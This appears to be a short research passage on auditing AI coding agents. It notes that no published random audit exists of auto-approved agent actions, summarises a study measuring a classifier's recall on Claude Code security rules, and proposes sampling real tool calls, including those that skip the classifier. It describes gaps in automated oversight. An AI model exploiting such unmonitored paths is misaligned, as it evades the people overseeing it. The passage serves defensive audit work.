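No one seems to have published a random audit of actions that an AI agent system approved automatically. None of the publications on auto mode, Auto-review or RADAR reports one, though the developers may run audits privately.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) shows that the method is practical on a small scale, though for written rules rather than agents' actions. It used a classifier to decide which of the security rules people write for Claude Code could be enforced by built-in controls. Two people then labeled 60 rules from each of three groups, without seeing the classifier's verdicts or each other's labels. Each labeled rule from the largest group counted as about 63 in the final estimate. The classifier's estimated recall was 67%, with an interval from 52% to 87%.

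Anthropic already has much of what it needs to make a similar estimate. It could draw a random sample of real tool calls, including project edits and other calls that skip the classifier, and have people examine the ones that ran. OpenAI could do the same with actions inside the Codex sandbox.
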